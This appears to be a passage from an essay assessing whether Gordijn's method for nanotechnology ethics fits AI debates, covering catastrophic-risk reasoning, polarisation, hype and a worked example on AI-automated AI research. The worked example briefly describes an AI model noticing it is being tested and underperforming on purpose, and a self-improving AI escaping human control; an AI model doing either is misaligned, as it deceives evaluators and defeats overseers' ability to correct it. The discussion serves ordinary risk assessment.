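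Gordijn could accept much of this. His method is for assessors, who can weigh both sides carefully while the public keeps arguing. The history of nanoparticles suggests that assessors may even need that argument to learn which questions to ask. But he would find it harder to maintain that polarisation is simply a fault to be corrected.

### Do extreme risks deserve equal treatment?

Balance may also be a mistake if one of the possible outcomes is catastrophic. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to critics who dismissed the existential risks of AI, but he thinks this rule applies to any hazardous technology.

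The rule gives the two sides of a debate different burdens of proof. In an example Price takes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, an emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts make the opposite choice, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Both decide how much evidence to require by considering which mistake would do more damage.

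Price also describes the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make them fail. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price's point is that the people who wanted to launch needed to show that it was safe. Splitting the difference between the two figures would have missed that point, even if it was balanced in a sense.

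Nordmann had objected to this kind of reasoning. He accused Nick Bostrom of taking a possibility seriously only because nobody could rule it out, and compared such reversals of the burden of proof to the tactics of creationists. The comparison works against someone who wants schools to teach an unsupported theory, but is less convincing against someone who wants researchers to investigate a possible disaster, since they can do so without believing that it will happen.

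Some invented numbers show how much the size of a disaster can matter. Suppose that one technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, while another is certain to kill 10,000 factory workers. The expected number of deaths, meaning the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, is 8 million for the first technology:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 8,000,000

By this measure the first technology is 800 times worse, even though it would most probably kill nobody. But if its chance of disaster were 1 in a billion, the expected deaths would be only 8, and the factory would be the more urgent problem. The ranking depends on a probability that nobody can measure directly when a technology is new. Price replies that risk managers often have to rely on rough and disputed expert estimates, and that doing nothing is also a choice.

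Price's rule is open to abuse. If tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand attention by describing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price admits this is a reasonable worry. He would rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm, and he adds that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. By that standard, Drexler's later warning about deliberately built weapons deserved further study more than grey goo, which Drexler had come to regard as a distraction.

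Gordijn's method can account for improbable catastrophes, such as the destruction of the biosphere. The second step assesses how likely research is to achieve its objectives. Since no one aims to destroy the biosphere, an assessor cannot use that test to dismiss the catastrophe as improbable. It belongs in the third step, where Gordijn asks about the magnitude of the risks as well as their probability.

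But Gordijn doesn't say how to combine the two. One assessor might multiply them, as in the example above. Another might think that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths, because it also prevents all future lives, and a third might refuse to base any decision on very small probabilities. All three could follow Gordijn's steps and reach different verdicts. His call for balance does not help them choose, since they disagree about how much weight each side should have.

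### When is a technology ready for ethical assessment?

The dispute about speculation has continued with quantum technologies. In *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025), Eline de Jong argues that the right kind of ethical question depends on how mature a technology is. She uses a nine-level scale, originally developed by NASA, that runs from basic research to a product on the market. At levels 1 to 3, when nobody knows whether the technology will work, she recommends studying the visions of it, including who promotes them and who would benefit. At levels 4 to 6, ethicists can begin to examine likely consequences, and at levels 7 to 9 those consequences become the main subject.

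This partly resolves the tension in Gordijn's position. Ethicists can start early, as he wanted, by taking his first step and asking what the research's objectives are. They can leave detailed forecasts of success and harm until they have something to base them on. De Jong would also have them ask whose objectives these are, which is not one of Gordijn's six questions.

She finds that ethicists often do the reverse. In 2025 she placed quantum computing and quantum communication at levels 1 to 3, yet ethicists were discussing their consequences. They paid less attention to quantum sensing, which uses quantum effects to make very precise measurements and was much closer to practical use. Shelley-Egan and De Jong make the same observation and recommend Nordmann and Rip's remedies. The two papers share an author, so they are not independent evidence that the field is repeating the mistakes of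 nanoethics.

De Jong allows an exception for catastrophic consequences. A large quantum computer could break the encryption that protects much of the world's data, and governments are already preparing to replace it. She thinks a threat this severe may justify early study, as long as people have realistic grounds for expecting it. But she leaves the question of when such an exception is warranted to further research, so the disagreement between Nordmann and Price remains unresolved for catastrophic risks, where it matters most.

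A technology can also stop being speculative while ethicists are still arguing about whether to discuss it. In 2007, Nordmann's examples of "if and then" included a proposal to change criminal law in case intelligent machines began to act more independently. By 2025, Shelley-Egan and De Jong, who share many of his concerns, were contrasting the quantum debate with the AI debate, which could already draw on real applications and incidents.

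## Can the method be used for disputes about AI?

Gordijn's 2005 article is only about nanotechnology, and he does not offer his method as a model for AI. Nobody else appears to have published an application of its three steps to AI. But Gordijn has since written about AI, and some disputes about it closely resemble the nanotechnology debate he was trying to fix.

### What has Gordijn said about AI?

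OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people tried it in the following week. In an editorial published in early 2023, Gordijn and the ethicist Henk ten Have described asking it for a newspaper column about modern Greece and then having it turn the column into a Shakespearean sonnet. They were impressed, although ChatGPT made odd factual mistakes and tended to repeat itself, and they asked whether it was an evolution or a revolution.

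If ChatGPT was an evolution, it was one more tool that academics might use to search for information, write a first draft or try out ideas. If it was a revolution, such systems might eventually take over whole areas of research, much as computers had come to beat the best chess players when few people at first believed they could. Gordijn and ten Have leaned towards evolution, but they thought that a proper assessment would require a systematic foresight study. They also thought it wise to prepare for a model that could soon write papers good enough to pass peer review.

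This advice partly fills a gap in the 2005 method, which gives an assessor no guidance when nobody knows whether research will succeed. In 2023 Gordijn and ten Have relied on common sense for the time being, while preparing for the possibility that they were wrong.

They were right to prepare. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, although a mathematician working on the same problem disputes the credit. Other scientists' experience is closer to the evolutionary reading. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in Britain and the United States, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. The right answer may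 depend on the subject, because a computer can check a proof but somebody still has to run a biology experiment. This supports Gordijn's older advice to assess one field at a time.

Gordijn has kept up his interest in AI. In July 2023 the DCU Institute of Ethics, his institute in Dublin, advertised a funded PhD on the ethics of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. *What's wrong with medical black box AI?* (Gordijn and ten Have, 2023) discusses medical systems whose workings doctors cannot inspect. The closest link to the nanotechnology article is Gordijn's (2024) editorial *The future of AI*, subtitled "navigating between fear and euphoria". He evidently saw the same two extremes in the AI debate.

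### Does his diagnosis fit?

In its 2025 statement *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, also says that optimistic and pessimistic extremes drive too many debates about AI. It takes long-term risks seriously, but thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task a human can, receives too much attention while existing models already need regulation.

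However, one of the fiercest quarrels about AI has been between two groups that both worry about it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that the letter drew attention to speculative risks and away from harms that the AI industry was already causing. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe the stereotypes that grew out of such exchanges. "Ethics" people supposedly care about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, while "Alignment" people supposedly care about human extinction. Gordijn's complaint that each side sees only benefits or only risks doesn't apply to these groups, since both are looking at risks.

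Bristow and colleagues argue that even this division is a caricature. Many people hold views from both camps, and others belong to neither, such as open-source developers, security professionals and "e/acc" supporters, who want to accelerate AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) makes a similar point with three visions of the future. It uses the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to represent the fear of extinction and the investor Marc Andreessen to represent the hope of unlimited abundance. The third vision centres on equity and the redistribution of power, and an assessor who balanced only the first two would leave it out.

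Bristow and colleagues do find real differences behind the stereotypes. The most important is probably about likelihood. People in the Alignment camp generally think that continued progress will eventually produce systems nobody can control, while people in the Ethics camp think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Their values also differ. The Alignment camp tends to count everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while the Ethics camp gives priority to people who are already badly off. Gordijn's method would be useful here because it treats values and likelihood separately. Two people could discover that they share a concern for the poor and disagree only about whether a machine could escape control, or the reverse.

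Bristow and colleagues explain how polarisation does damage, which Gordijn did not. When people sort themselves into opposing groups, they stereotype each other more easily. They also hear less from "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side on some point and so make its views easier to understand. Bristow and colleagues fear that AI could then become a partisan issue, as climate change and the pandemic did, and that this would block regulation. This danger is more specific than a public backlash. However, their evidence comes mostly from other conflicts, so it shows only what could happen to the AI debate.

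The complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is a newer version of Nordmann's argument that ethical concern is scarce. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the complaint in two premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and leads companies and politicians to focus on the future. The second is that these effects distract people from the harms AI causes today.

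Swoboda and colleagues think the argument lacks evidence. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains the growth more simply than talk of extinction does. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future harms. This reply is fair, and Nordmann and Rip's case against speculation has a similar problem. But a lack of evidence for distraction doesn't prove that it isn't happening. One of the colleagues also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, so he has a stake in the question.

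### Is the picture of AI out of date?

Gordijn could call the early vision of nanotechnology obsolete because it centred on one machine, the assembler. AGI is harder to define, and Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that this vagueness helps its promoters. Ordinary hype promises something fairly soon, so people find out when it fails, whereas "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, which nobody can check in the present. Supporters of a vague technology can also change what they are promising and keep investors interested, which is harder with a technology that has a narrow purpose, such as insulin, because it either works or doesn't.

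Belsunces Gonçalves adds that fear can be part of the hype. Investors who say they are protecting humanity from extinction can present a very risky bet as a moral duty. Gordijn treated dreams and nightmares as opposites and did not consider that the same person might profit from both.

The theory works better for the grandest promises than for nearer ones, because people can already check whether AI proves theorems or writes software, but not whether it will bring an interstellar civilisation. Some outdated pictures of AI also make it look too weak. Bristow and colleagues record that some critics dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect", which is hard to reconcile with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Gordijn's advice to compare visions with what laboratories are doing is still good, but the comparison can make some extreme forecasts about AI look more plausible, whereas in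 2005 it made those about nanotechnology look less relevant.

### How does AI differ from nanotechnology in 2005?

Nobody had built an assembler when Gordijn wrote, but AI systems are in wide use, so researchers can test them and study actual accidents. De Jong, who matches ethical questions to a technology's maturity, uses AI as an example of how ethicists can examine design choices, potential uses and the direct effects of use. The worry about speculation is therefore much smaller, at least for present systems. But wide use adds a drawback to Gordijn's last resort, halting the research. Withdrawing a product that people already rely on can cause harm, and an assessor would have to count that harm too.

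AI is also difficult to divide into fields. Gordijn's water filter and surveillance device were separate objects, but a single language model can write a sonnet, summarise medical research and help someone write software. An assessor can still examine the use of AI in hospitals separately from its use in schools. But a company trains a model before customers have chosen most of its uses, so the decision to train it affects many fields at once.

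Specialised systems can also cross boundaries. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues easily repurposed a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than known ones. An assessor who had classified the system as medicine would have approved of its objectives and probably its prospects, and might not have considered weapons until the third step, if at all.

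Another difference is that some of the people building AI warn that it could be catastrophic. Executives of technology companies signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Bristow and colleagues point out that such warnings can help a company by making its products sound powerful, attracting staff and investors, and possibly leading to rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. But Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and others without those interests also signed the statement. A company's warning may be true even if the company profits from it, so it needs the same checks that Nordmann and Rip wanted for promises.

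### A worked example: AI systems that do AI research

AI systems that do AI research are a good test of the method, because the field is fairly specific and people disagree sharply about it. The example is only an illustration, not an assessment by Gordijn or anyone else.

The first step is to identify the field and its objectives. These AI systems help to design new models, produce training data and find faults in their successors. The immediate objective is to make better AI more quickly. Whether this is worth striving for depends on what the better AI would do, so an assessor has to look outside the field. Andreessen believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", and on that view speed is desirable. MIRI expects an AI that surpasses human intelligence to disempower or wipe out humanity, which makes speed a reason for alarm. Someone who cares most about equity would want to know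 who will own the results.

So the first step makes people say what the speed is for, though it doesn't settle the dispute. A laboratory might want to cure diseases sooner or just to beat its competitors, and the second aim is much harder to defend as a benefit to everyone. It might also want to automate research on making AI safe, which would justify automating that research but not necessarily the rest. The same system could probably do both safety research and other research, so the two would be as hard to separate as therapy and enhancement.

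The second step is to ask whether the research will achieve its objectives, and two accounts from the same laboratory differ on this. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The laboratory's internal measure of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the laboratory attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

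The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Faisal (2026) reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu also credited the technique with the faster schedule. He said that humans would keep oversight of the process, and did not claim that it runs by itself.

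The accounts may not contradict each other. Three of the four models came after Argon, so things could have changed. A laboratory can also release models more often without its underlying progress speeding up. And AI can do a great deal of the work without saving much time overall. Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 30 writing code and 70 running experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes:

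30/10 + 70 = 73 days

Research would then go about 1.4 times as fast, even if AI wrote all the code. These numbers are invented, but they show why the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Gordijn's second step helps because it returns the assessor to the objective. If the objective is faster progress, the laboratory has to show faster progress, and the share of code and the number of releases are not enough evidence of that.

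But the second step also has a flaw that did not show up in the case of nanomedicine. Gordijn counts a good chance of success in a field's favour, but in automated AI research the main danger grows with success. Swoboda and colleagues describe the feared process, often called an intelligence explosion. An AI system improves itself, the improved version is better at making further improvements, and the cycle continues until the system far exceeds human intelligence. If it has also acquired goals that conflict with human interests, people may be unable to stop it. Google DeepMind's October finding would therefore count against the field in the second step but reassure an assessor in the third. An assessor who took the steps one at a time could easily miss this connection between success and danger.

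The third step is to ask whether the problems can be justified or overcome. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, opposes a general pause but thinks regulation could help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law for the leading laboratories. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. It would also make the laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

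Most of this fits Gordijn's account of risk management fairly well. The wait would be one way of adapting the field without halting it. Whether it would be long enough depends on how quickly testers can find a dangerous fault. An AI model, unlike a nanoparticle, might notice that it is being tested and do worse on purpose. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers this possibility under chemical and biological risks, in a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". A good test result is therefore stronger evidence of safety for a nanoparticle than for an AI model.

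David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry, or part of it, shapes regulation to suit itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The law would cover Anthropic, among other companies, but a rule that slowed everyone down might protect those already ahead. None of Gordijn's six questions concerns who proposes a remedy or who would gain from it, so an assessor could follow the method faithfully and never consider Sacks's objection. An assessor would consider it if they asked whose objectives a remedy serves, as De Jong asks about technologies.

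A company may profit from a safety rule that everyone needs, so the objection doesn't show that the plan would fail. The third step can at least separate the two issues, because whether a 90-day wait gives testers enough time doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. Sacks's charge matters more for the design of the rule. For instance, if the government chose the evaluators and the laboratories had no say, it would be harder for Anthropic to turn the tests to its advantage.

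Even if everyone agreed on the facts, and the wait would remove most of the danger, the method could not be used to decide whether the remaining risk was justified. Price would want the developers to show that going ahead was safe. Someone who expected automated research to save millions of lives might accept the risk, since a delay would also lead to deaths.

Gordijn also assumes that somebody can adapt or halt a field once an assessor has judged it unsatisfactory. In AI, several companies and countries are competing, and a laboratory that stopped alone might let a less careful one take the lead. Some developers would see that as a reason to continue research they consider dangerous, and Gordijn gives no guidance on whether it is a good reason.
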